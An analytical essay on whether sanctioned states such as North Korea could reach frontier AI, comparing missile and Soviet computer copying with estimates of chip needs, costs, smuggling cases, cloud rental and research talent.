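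| KN-11 | 2016 | Developed at home | Foreign help, perhaps Chinese or Pakistani |
| Hwasong-12, 14 and 15 | 2017 | Built at home from a Soviet engine design | Engines developed and made abroad |

Some physical evidence fits poorly with the usual account. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean freighter on its way to Yemen and found Scuds with Russian lettering and Soviet-style serial numbers on their engine parts. The Nodong that Iran displayed in 1998 also had Cyrillic lettering on it. By contrast, when Iraq tried to copy the Scud in the 1980s, its parts, some of which it ordered from Germany, looked different from the originals.

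The small number of tests is odd too. 38 North's *Master Proliferator or Simple Front Company?* counts three known flights of the copied Scud, whereas Iraq made ten launches just to test longer fuel tanks. Arms Control Wonk's *Why So Few Nodong Tests?* (2009) explains the small number by noting that North Korea had been working on missiles since the mid-1960s, with Chinese cooperation from the early 1970s, and that the Nodong did not involve cutting-edge technology. The North Koreans may also have learned things from Iran's wartime launches that they would otherwise have needed tests to learn. Even so, it is very unusual for a country's first missiles to work almost every time.

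North Korea also tried to hire the missiles' designers. Schiller concludes from several conflicting reports that ten engineers from the Makeyev design bureau, which had developed the Scud B, visited North Korea in 1992. About 60 more, some with their families, tried to fly there that October, but the Russian authorities stopped them. Others may have made the trip undetected.

The Unha rocket is better evidence of what North Korea could do for itself. It put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, and South Korea recovered the first stage from the sea. Some parts came from Britain, Switzerland, the United States and China, and others from dismantled Scuds. Photographs of an earlier launch showed poor riveting. By Schiller's count, North Korea needed about 20 years and three failed launches to succeed, roughly what one would expect of a poor country building a large rocket.

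### The "bluff" and the tests of 2017

Schiller had taken a stronger position in RAND's *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* (2012). He compared five explanations of the programme and judged the "bluff" hypothesis the most plausible. On this view, the programme was mainly political. Its purpose was to deter other countries and strengthen the regime at home by creating the impression of a serious threat, and having missiles ready for use mattered less. According to the Nautilus Institute, which quoted his findings that November, he thought North Korea had probably been launching old Soviet or Russian missiles, and that any it had made itself could not be very reliable or accurate. He expected each launch to use up a limited stock and teach the North Koreans little.

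Launches over the next few years weakened that theory. North Korea had launched 30 missiles of Scud size or larger between April 1984 and January 2014, but it launched 64 between February 2014 and the end of 2018. A country using up a small stock it could not replace would be unlikely to launch so many. Some of the new types also failed repeatedly. The Musudan succeeded once in nine known or rumoured attempts, which Schiller says is what to expect from a first batch of prototypes. More failures may therefore mean that North Korea did more of the work itself.

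The Hwasong-12 flew successfully in May 2017, and the larger Hwasong-14 flew twice in July. Schiller, Theodore Postol and Robert Schmucker calculated that the July missiles had carried very small payloads and could not have delivered a nuclear warhead to the American mainland, as Mecklin (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. NK News' *The Hwasong-14* replied that Western analysts were dangerously underestimating the missile's range. On 29 November, the Hwasong-15 reached an altitude of almost 4,500 km. Schiller accepts that it could evidently carry a substantial payload 10,000 km or more.

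So the 2012 study was wrong, or at least soon out of date, about the size of the threat. But the 2017 tests do not disprove its claim that North Korea depended on foreign technology, because an imported engine can carry a warhead as far as a domestic one.

### Where the engines came from

The most public argument began in August 2017, when Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*. He observed that no other country had moved from medium-range to intercontinental missiles so quickly. His explanation was that North Korea had acquired a high-performance engine from abroad. He identified it as a modified engine from the RD-250 family, which Soviet designers had developed for their own intercontinental missiles.

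Elleman suggested that a few disgruntled workers or badly paid guards could have sold several dozen engines to smugglers. Each engine was less than two metres tall, so a train could have carried them through Russia. SpaceWar's *NKorean missiles based on motor from ex-Soviet plant* quotes him as saying that he was not accusing the Ukrainian government. He told CNN, in remarks the Cato Institute reproduced, that the source could be Russian, but he thought Ukraine more likely because people had seen the modified version there.

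The Ukrainian manufacturer, Yuzhmash, and the associated design bureau, Yuzhnoye, both denied this. Yuzhnoye told SpaceNews that North Korea had received outside help, but not from Yuzhnoye. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian intelligence for the story. But *Ukraine Says Its Rocket Engines Not Behind North Korea's Missile Success* (Peterson, 2017) describes how the Ukrainian security service caught two North Korean spies in 2011 trying to steal rocket technology from Yuzhnoye's engineers.

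American intelligence officials also disagreed with Elleman. They told Reuters that North Korea could make the engines itself but, as the Australian broadcaster SBS noted, gave no supporting details. The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017) reports that American intelligence took a more cautious position, tracing the design to the RD-250 family but reaching no confident view of where North Korea's engines had come from. A speaker quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine denies selling North Korea nuclear missile engines* (2017) asked why North Koreans educated in the Soviet Union could not build an engine that Soviet scientists had built in the 1950s.

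Schiller points out that nobody saw North Korea develop the engine. Soviet engineers fired the RD-250 on test stands 1,860 times over six years, but only two North Korean firings of the new engine were known before it flew. He allows for a few secret ones but doubts that satellites would have missed hundreds. The comparison is a little unfair because the Soviet total includes years of later modifications. Schiller's notes list 145 firings for the early development, and a team with finished drawings might need fewer, but 145 is still far more than two. The easiest explanation is that North Korea got complete engines from abroad, though Soviet drawings with experienced advisers might also explain the gap. In either case, North Korea would have avoided most of the development work.

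### Solid fuel and the war in Ukraine

A stock of stolen liquid-fuel engines cannot explain North Korea's solid-fuel missiles. Crews can launch a solid-fuel missile at short notice, whereas a liquid-fuel Nodong has to stand upright for about an hour while they fill it. Before 2015, North Korea's largest known solid-fuel motor was 0.65 metres across. The KN-11, a submarine-launched missile that flew successfully in August 2016, had a motor about 1.4 metres across, and Schiller again suspects foreign help. A land-based version followed in February 2017. North Korea then flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, in 2023, and a larger one, the Hwasong-19, in 2024. Whatever it received from outside, it has kept up a varied missile programme for many years.

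The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote in July 2026 that the North Korean missiles Russia fired at Ukraine performed poorly until Russian upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight. It added that North Korea probably still lacks the targeting systems it would need for precision strikes. The early failures suggest that the missiles were North Korean products, since proven Russian ones should have worked better. The later improvement shows that a patron at war can offer repeated use in combat and experienced people to correct the faults.

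### Copying the IBM System/360

IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964. It was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger machine without rewriting software. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, though some were good. The BESM-6, a fast scientific computer that Sergei Lebedev's team designed in the mid-1960s, owed little to any American machine.

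In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of building a computer family around its own designs. Lebedev opposed the decision. In December 1969 the government agreed to share the work with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. They called the result the Unified System, or Ryad. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) attributes the choice largely to software. A compatible machine could run the enormous stock of programs that IBM and its customers had already written, and IBM's manuals were easy to obtain.

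The engineers had to reproduce the instruction set, the list of basic operations that programs can call on, and design circuits to carry it out, but they did not have to copy IBM's machines part by part. Factories also had to produce the circuits in quantity, along with memory and disk drives. The first Ryad machines appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM's announcement. By then IBM had replaced the System/360 with the System/370, announced in 1970. A second Ryad series, modelled on the System/370, began to appear in about 1977. After most of a decade of work, the bloc's newest machines were still about seven years behind.

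The Soviet Union also tried to copy chips. According to *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller's history of the chip industry, a Soviet student came home from the United States in the 1960s with a Texas Instruments integrated circuit, and Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, ordered that it be copied exactly within three months. The KGB later had a section, Directorate T, for stealing Western technology. But a stolen chip does not reveal the temperatures, chemicals and adjustments used to make it. Miller cites a 1985 CIA study that found the Soviet Union regularly produced copies of Intel and Motorola processors about five years after the originals.

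The Soviet Union had some of the best mathematicians in the world, and they did important work on algorithms, but they could not make a factory produce clean silicon or reliable disk drives. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, puts much of the blame on the planned economy. A factory met its plan by delivering machines, so it had little reason to maintain them or help customers use them, even when the designs were foreign.

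Some Soviet engineers later said that the decision to copy IBM had destroyed a promising industry of their own. They may be right that it took talent away from original work, but Soviet designs would have depended on the same factories. Ryad gave the bloc thousands of largely compatible computers and a great deal of ready-made software that it would have needed many years to write itself, but it did not enable the bloc to catch up with IBM.

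### Fixed and moving targets

North Korea and the Soviet Union both acquired the technology they copied years late, but the delay hurt North Korea much less because a missile with a 1960s engine can still reach its target. A computer based on a 1964 design was already outdated when it left a Soviet factory in 1972. Frontier AI changes faster than computers did then. A state that needed even three years to reproduce today's best model would finish far behind the frontier, and its engineers would have spent those years on methods that others were abandoning. A state that downloads or steals a finished model avoids this delay, although its copy will also become outdated.

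Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect because it is digital, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Adding missiles to the comparison makes some of these differences clearer:

| | Bomb | Long-range missile | Frontier AI model |
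|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed: a 1945 design still works | Mostly fixed, though defences improve | Moves every few months |
| Scarce material | Uranium-235 or plutonium | Powerful engines | Advanced chips |
| Ease of copying | Hard: each bomb needs its own fissile material | Hard: a factory has to make each one | Easy for the finished file, hard for the ability to make the next |
| Need for testing | Small for a gun-type bomb, larger for other designs | Hundreds of engine firings, usually ten or more flights | Constant, but on the developer's own computers |
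| Visibility | Outsiders detect explosions; plants can stay hidden | Outsiders can track every flight | A copied file is almost invisible; a large data centre is not |

A state may not need to keep up with the leaders, however. The Soviet Union designed nuclear weapons and sent people into space with computers well behind American ones, because those jobs needed only a fixed amount of computing. Similarly, a government that wants to search its citizens' messages for signs of dissent needs only a model that does this well enough, and it loses little if a better one appears abroad. It can also wait for more efficient algorithms to make such a model affordable.

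The strength of this objection depends on what the AI would be used against. An old model becomes less useful for hacking when defenders use newer ones to find and fix the weaknesses it would exploit. People's bodies can't be patched like software, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen this year could still do so in five years, although vaccines and detection might have improved. A state that wants AI for a military contest with a stronger power faces the same problem the Soviet Union did, because its opponent will be using a newer model.

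## Whether a sanctioned state can gather the computing power

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the sceptics' case about chips is. The number of chips a training run needs depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice and the time available:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (chip speed × share of speed achieved × seconds)

The largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To match it in 100 days, a state would need about 145,000 chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. This assumes the chips average 40 per cent of their rated speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 200 megawatts.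 The 100,000 GPUs in Yudkowsky and Soares's warning could do the same job in about 145 days.

Forty per cent is generous. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 per cent for the main part of training when they estimated costs at two Chinese companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. One reason was that the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but moves data between chips more slowly. At 15 per cent, the example needs about 386,000 chips.

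The example also describes a model from 2025. Nobody has published a compute estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, but their developers are spending much more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### The price in money and electricity

Running 145,000 chips for 100 days takes about 350 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the run would cost $520 million to just over $1 billion.

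Buying the chips costs far more, especially through smugglers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions a smuggled order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Nvidia's newer B300 is a little over twice as fast, so the run would need about 64,000 of them, in 8,000 servers of eight chips each. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* cites a price of about $1 million for such a server on China's grey market in April 2026. By autumn, the price there had reached $2.8 million, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

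| Way of getting the chips | Price | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for 100 days | $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour | $0.5 to $1 billion |
| Buy B300 servers at the international price | $600,000 per server | $4.8 billion |
| Buy smuggled H100s at the 2024 price | $50,000 per chip | $7.2 billion |
| Buy B300 servers in China, April 2026 | $1 million per server | $8.1 billion |
| Buy B300 servers in China, autumn 2026 | $2.8 million per server | $22.6 billion |

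North Korea could find some of this money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025 and nearly $7 billion in all. A year of theft on the scale of 2025 would cover the cost of renting the chips, but North Korea would need to find a company willing to rent to it. The estimated total would be enough to buy the chips at the international price, but not at the prices smugglers charged in 2026. The same money also has to pay for missiles and imports.

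Electricity is less of an obstacle than people often suppose. South Korea's statistics office puts North Korea's annual generation at about 25 terawatt-hours, an average of just under 3,000 megawatts. The computing in the example would use about 7 per cent of that. This is a heavy load for a country with frequent blackouts, but a dictatorship can give one site priority over everybody else.

Older chips make the problem much worse, and a state can't make up for them simply by collecting more. Nvidia's Tesla P100, released in 2016, performs about 2.1 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the same run would need about 7 million of them. At 300 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 2,000 megawatts, or about 70 per cent of North Korea's average output. Nvidia almost certainly never made that many. At $5,000 each they would have cost about $35 billion, but the company's total data-centre sales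 over the following three years were less than $6 billion.

### The cost of the runs that fail

These figures cover only the final training run, and the experiments leading up to it can cost far more. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10 per cent of it going to the final training runs of models it released.

Final runs also accounted for a minority of research compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The share was about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The whole project in the worked example would cost between $5 billion and $11 billion in rented compute at OpenAI's ratio, or between $2.3 billion and $4.6 billion at MiniMax's.

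A follower may not need all those experiments, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, especially because Anthropic says the company extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because Z.ai was also behind the frontier but had a share similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu treat the question as open, since they have data on only three companies and the error margins for each are wide.

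According to the same disclosures, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, although Z.ai's figure covers only what it paid to outside providers. Neither company led the field, but both built respectable models on budgets that a sanctioned government could match. North Korean hackers steal several times that much in a typical year. However, both companies had many engineers and could rent computing power openly, which a sanctioned government can't do.

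### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in their worldwide data set and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries combined. These shares are approximate because the data set covered only a minority of existing machines and China may conceal some of its machines.

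Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip. The 145,000 chips in the example would therefore be less than 1 per cent of the world's supply but about 7 per cent of China's. People worry that somebody might collect them unnoticed because they are such a small share of the world market.

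### Smuggling

AI chips are smuggled into China on a large scale. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI later put the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power. Both organisations extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, which makes its range wide.

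The known cases vary enormously in size:

| Case | What investigators or reporters allege | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, United States | Staff steered servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia | About 80,000 ordered |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | The company imported more chips than inspectors found in its data centres | About 50,000 unaccounted for |
| Hao Global, United States | Chips reached China, according to a plea deal | 1,776 |
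| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China | About 590 |
| Janford Realtor, United States | A property company with no property deals bought chips for China | A few hundred |

The Super Micro case shows what a large operation requires. According to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors say that a senior vice-president of the server maker and two associates directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the group allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had left, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers on the eve of a government inspection. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei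 Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The vice-president has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large.

Epoch AI estimates that the servers in that case amounted to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the amount required in the worked example. The largest smuggling operation that prosecutors have described, which allegedly involved a co-founder of the server maker, therefore ordered about enough chips for one training run at the 2025 frontier, and those chips went to many buyers over two years. A state that wanted all the chips would need an operation just as large and would have to keep them together after delivery.

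Large orders also leave evidence. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reports that officials complained Nvidia should have noticed OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its orders would have needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running. Nvidia answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was not a red flag. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026, after the servers had shipped.

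China is an unusually good place to receive smuggled chips. Selling them is not illegal there, so dozens of distributors can advertise openly, and Chinese cloud companies have the buildings and staff to use them. North Korea has no comparable market and would probably have to buy from these distributors, then move the chips across another border.

Russia seems to be trying something of the kind. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. The largest offer, according to TechRadar, came in October, when Foshan Runli Technology used its Russian-language Telegram channel to advertise 80 B300 servers that it said were in Malaysia. They would hold 640 chips and cost about $80 million at April's grey-market price. Trade records show that Runli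 shipped servers and semiconductors to Russia and that one customer supplied the Russian military, but WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips. If the offer was genuine, it amounted to 1 per cent of the B300s in the worked example, which is too few to build a frontier model but plenty to run one that somebody else has trained.

### Renting through a front company

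A state could rent chips abroad over the internet, without having to smuggle them across a border or power them itself. Chinese companies already rent on a large scale. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an American review of how they legally used chips overseas that they could not buy. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that deal alone would provide more than two-thirds of the computing power in the example.

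Hyuk Kim, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warned on 38 North that North Korea could use shell companies to reach cloud services in the same way. DatacenterDynamics noted that he did not accuse any particular provider of having such a customer. But the country already has years of experience using front companies to get round sanctions on its weapons programmes.

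A front company could probably rent enough computing power for a small project. DeepSeek reported that the final run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Renting about 1,200 chips for 100 days would provide that much time and cost $4 million to $8 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Many customers rent on that scale, and most are unremarkable. The price excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments and, more importantly, its researchers.

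A request for 145,000 chips in one place would be much harder to disguise. Few customers are that large, and a provider building a data centre for one will want to know who is paying. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that a new American rule in November 2026 required overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users. A convincing front company registered outside those countries might still get through. The state would then depend for months on a supplier that could switch off the machines, and perhaps keep whatever was on them, as soon as it learned who the customer was.

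Splitting a training run among many small rentals would hide it better but slow it down. During training, chips have to combine their results constantly, and ordinary internet links are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Developers have trained smaller models across separate sites by having the sites share results less often, though nobody is known to have trained a frontier model this way. A finished model is easier to run on scattered rentals, because each rented server can answer requests by itself.

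### Chinese chips

A sanctioned state might buy Chinese chips instead, since American law has less control over their sale. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it were as efficient in practice as an H100, the example would require about 180,000 of them.

China has few AI chips to spare. According to Tom's Hardware, the country's chip designers will supply up to 3.5 million in 2026, about a million of them made overseas, while demand is well above 5 million. Huawei accounts for 1.6 million, so 180,000 would be about a ninth of its output. Chinese companies want AI chips badly enough to pay more than four times the international price for a smuggled B300 server. Beijing could order Huawei to serve a foreign government first, but that would take chips from China's own AI industry.

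Chinese chips are also harder to use for training. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. It says Chinese laboratories preferred American chips because they performed better, were in larger supply and had more mature software. Chinese chips may have become more common in training since then, as Huawei has improved its products and American chips have become scarcer. But engineers in China can ask Huawei for help when something fails, whereas a North Korean team would have this help only if Beijing allowed it.

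### Making chips at home

Home production is the least promising option. Even the P100 needed a 16-nanometre manufacturing process, and Russia's most advanced commercial production is at about 90 nanometres, which leading companies had reached by the mid-2000s. (These figures are now more names for generations of technology than measurements.) Iran and North Korea are further behind. To close the gap, a country would need machines that only a few foreign firms make, and then years of practice before enough of its chips worked. China has a large electronics industry and has spent many billions of dollars on this, but it still imports AI chips illegally. The Soviet Union's trouble with copied processors was milder because those chips were far simpler.

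### Keeping the cluster running

Even if the state gets its 145,000 chips, they will start to fail almost immediately. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. More than half came from faults in the chips or their memory. At the same rate per chip, 145,000 chips would suffer about 69 interruptions a day, or one every 21 minutes. Each time, the team would have to find the faulty part, replace it and restart training from the last saved copy.

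Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems. A company spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* argued that this made it very difficult to build a data centre from smuggled parts. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and Chinese companies' evident use of smuggled chips suggests that he exaggerated. But China has repair shops and a supply of used parts. A state without them would have to buy spares in advance or take working servers apart to mend others, so its cluster would shrink as the training run went on.

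To build a large cluster, the buyer has to obtain thousands of high-speed switches and a great many optical cables as well as the chips. Smugglers often deal in small lots, and one Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A cluster assembled this way would mix chips of different ages and speeds, and the slower chips would hold back the faster ones in a synchronised run. The chips would then achieve well below 40 per cent of their rated speed, and the number needed would rise in proportion.

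All of this matters less to a state with more modest plans. A few dozen servers can run a copied model for a hacking unit, and if one breaks, the others keep running.

### When the same model needs fewer chips

All these obstacles become smaller as algorithmic efficiency improves. This is the best argument for the shortcut claim, because the state only has to wait and does not need to smuggle on a large scale.

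Researchers disagree a good deal about how fast this happens. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year and to Aschenbrenner's estimate. Other estimates are nearer sixfold. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), arrived at figures from 16 to 60. Small differences in the annual rate become huge when they compound over three years:

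| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall after three years | Chips for the same run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | About 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 6 times | 216 times | About 670 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | About 35 | 50 kilowatts |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | Fewer than one | 1 kilowatt |

Even at the slowest rate, a buyer would need only 5,400 H100-class chips or their equivalent, about 300 B300 servers. That is less than four times the number Runli offered its Russian customers. Renting the chips would cost $19 million to $39 million. If these numbers held, a determined state could have the hardware by 2028 to train a model as good as the best of 2025.

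The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. It would mean that anyone with one good chip and 100 days could reproduce Grok 4. Scher measured how quickly later models caught up with earlier ones, so his figures may include gains from training on stronger models' outputs or tuning to do well on tests, as well as gains from better algorithms. A rate measured over a short period may also not last for three years. I put more weight on the first two rows, though even these differ by a factor of eight.

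Better methods also help whoever has the most chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), explain that greater efficiency lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability, and also lets everyone train a better model on the same budget. If efficiency triples each year, a company that keeps the same 145,000 chips can, after three years, do a training run equivalent to one with 27 times the computing power today. By the time the state that waited had a model like Grok 4, the company would have a far better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to discover most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, which gives them and their governments some time to prepare.

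This is a good answer to the fear that a poor state could overtake the leaders, but a much weaker answer to dangers that depend on AI reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help make a pathogen.

Some of the savings may also be out of reach for small projects. Earlier work had credited algorithms with an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main improvements from that period on small models and found a gain of less than 10 times. They estimated that the remaining improvements added a further factor of less than 10. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed.

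If future improvements work the same way, the 5,400 chips in the table are too few, because a rate measured on huge runs would overstate the savings on a smaller one. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the other improvements they tested depended little on scale, and a state starting now would use transformers from the start. A run on 5,400 chips is also much larger than their experiments. Their work is a reason to trust the lower rows of the table less than the first.

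Waiting also leaves the state dependent on other people's discoveries. Epoch AI points out that developers with little compute have an incentive to find efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, but that testing whether a method still works at scale often takes a lot of compute. The leading companies can run those tests and now publish fewer of the results. A government could therefore have enough chips for a more efficient training run and still not know how to do it.

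## Whether money can replace scientific institutions

A government that has enough chips but doesn't know how to use them can try to hire people who do, rather than wait years for universities and company laboratories to train them. How far this works depends on what those institutions do and where the government is allowed to recruit.

### What institutions do

Scientific institutions train researchers and give them reasons to stay. They let people report bad results without fear. They also pass on the practical skill of running a very large training job, most of which is never published.

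*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from Abu Dhabi, describes that last skill in unusual detail. During training, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. It should fall slowly, but sometimes it jumps. The team counted 267 of these spikes in the first phase of training its largest model. It went back to an earlier saved copy 29 times, once discarding more than 4,000 steps of work. Most spikes are brief and come with little warning, so someone has to decide which ones to ignore. The team wrote a program that checks the loss every half hour and restarts training after ten bad steps in a row. It based this program on one it had used for its previous model, and a new team would not have had that earlier program to work from.

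The team also published its code, its training logs and 380 intermediate copies of the models. Anyone, including engineers in Tehran, can therefore download for free some knowledge that used to stay inside a few laboratories. This helps weak states, but mostly those whose engineers can already follow a training log.

Honest reporting is harder to acquire than material a state can download. A team that lets test questions into its training data will get high scores, and a sponsor who cannot judge the science sees only the scores. Iraq's nuclear scientists did not want to tell Saddam Hussein that they would miss their deadline. The same fear in an AI project could lead a team to produce a model that does well on tests but poorly on other tasks, and the leader might find out only after everyone else.

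### xAI's two years

xAI is the best evidence that a sponsor can move fast. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven colleagues, most of them from laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it released its first model that November. In 2024 it raised about $12 billion and installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. By July 2025 it had Grok 4, the model in the worked example on computing power, which matched or beat the older companies' best models on several tests.

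A very rich man who started without a laboratory reached the frontier in about two years, but he did so in a country where he could buy the chips legally and hire people his rivals had trained. Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *The Moonshot* that hiring from a leading laboratory amounts to "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because the new employees bring their old employer's methods with them. He expects this to become less effective as laboratories share less information internally and rely more on their own AI systems.

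Money helped xAI less in keeping its staff and its competitive position. More than half of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by early 2026. Leicht reports that Anthropic, a competitor, now pays $1.25 billion a month to rent the Memphis cluster, Colossus. xAI would probably have kept those chips if it had expected to win with them, though renting them out may be good business.

A sanctioned state can't recruit this way. In 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency developer, spoke about the technology at a conference in Pyongyang. An American court later sentenced him to more than five years in prison for helping North Korea evade sanctions. An AI researcher with job offers from several Californian companies would need an extraordinary reason to take that risk. So although xAI is strong evidence of what a billionaire can do in an open economy, it is only weak evidence of what North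 Korea could do.

### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek also began with a rich backer. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls stopped their sale. The company became famous in January 2025, when people learned that it had trained a model close to the best American ones, supposedly for $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, and outside experts put the true cost of the computing closer to half a billion dollars.

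Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. The papers had 223 authors, and a research database gave affiliations for 201 of them:

| Career history | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 | 55% |
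| Some time at an American institution | 49 | 24% |
| Five years or more at American institutions | 9 | 4% |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences network had employed or trained 53 of the researchers. The 31 people who worked on all five papers were also experienced, with a median of 501 citations each, compared with 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1 model.

Some of these records look wrong. They place a few of the company's authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at an American healthcare group, probably because the database mixes up records for people who share a name. Such errors would mostly add foreign employers, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 per cent. In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers and found that a similar share, 145 of 271 authors, had only ever worked or studied in China.

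The update also reports that 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence of whether China keeps its scientists in general, because the sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. A researcher who left for California and stayed there would rarely appear in it.

Liang's fund paid the salaries, but the Chinese state and foreign employers had spent decades training the researchers it hired. The Stanford Review says in an opinion piece that many of China's leading AI researchers earned doctorates at American universities, and that a generation of them trained at Microsoft's research laboratory in China. They took home what the article calls the tacit art of doing research. A hedge fund in Tripoli or Pyongyang offering the same salaries would have found hardly anyone qualified to hire.

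### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to a fair test of whether money can replace scientific institutions. It has great wealth and about ten million people, most of them foreigners, and it had almost no AI research of its own before the late 2010s. It is also an autocracy, though on good terms with the United States.

Its first large success was Falcon, a family of open-weight models from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, was for a time among the strongest models anyone could download. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Several of the researchers came from LightOn, a French start-up, and three of them soon left to found their own company. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models. Abu Dhabi's spending produced one very good model but did not keep the emirate near the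 frontier.

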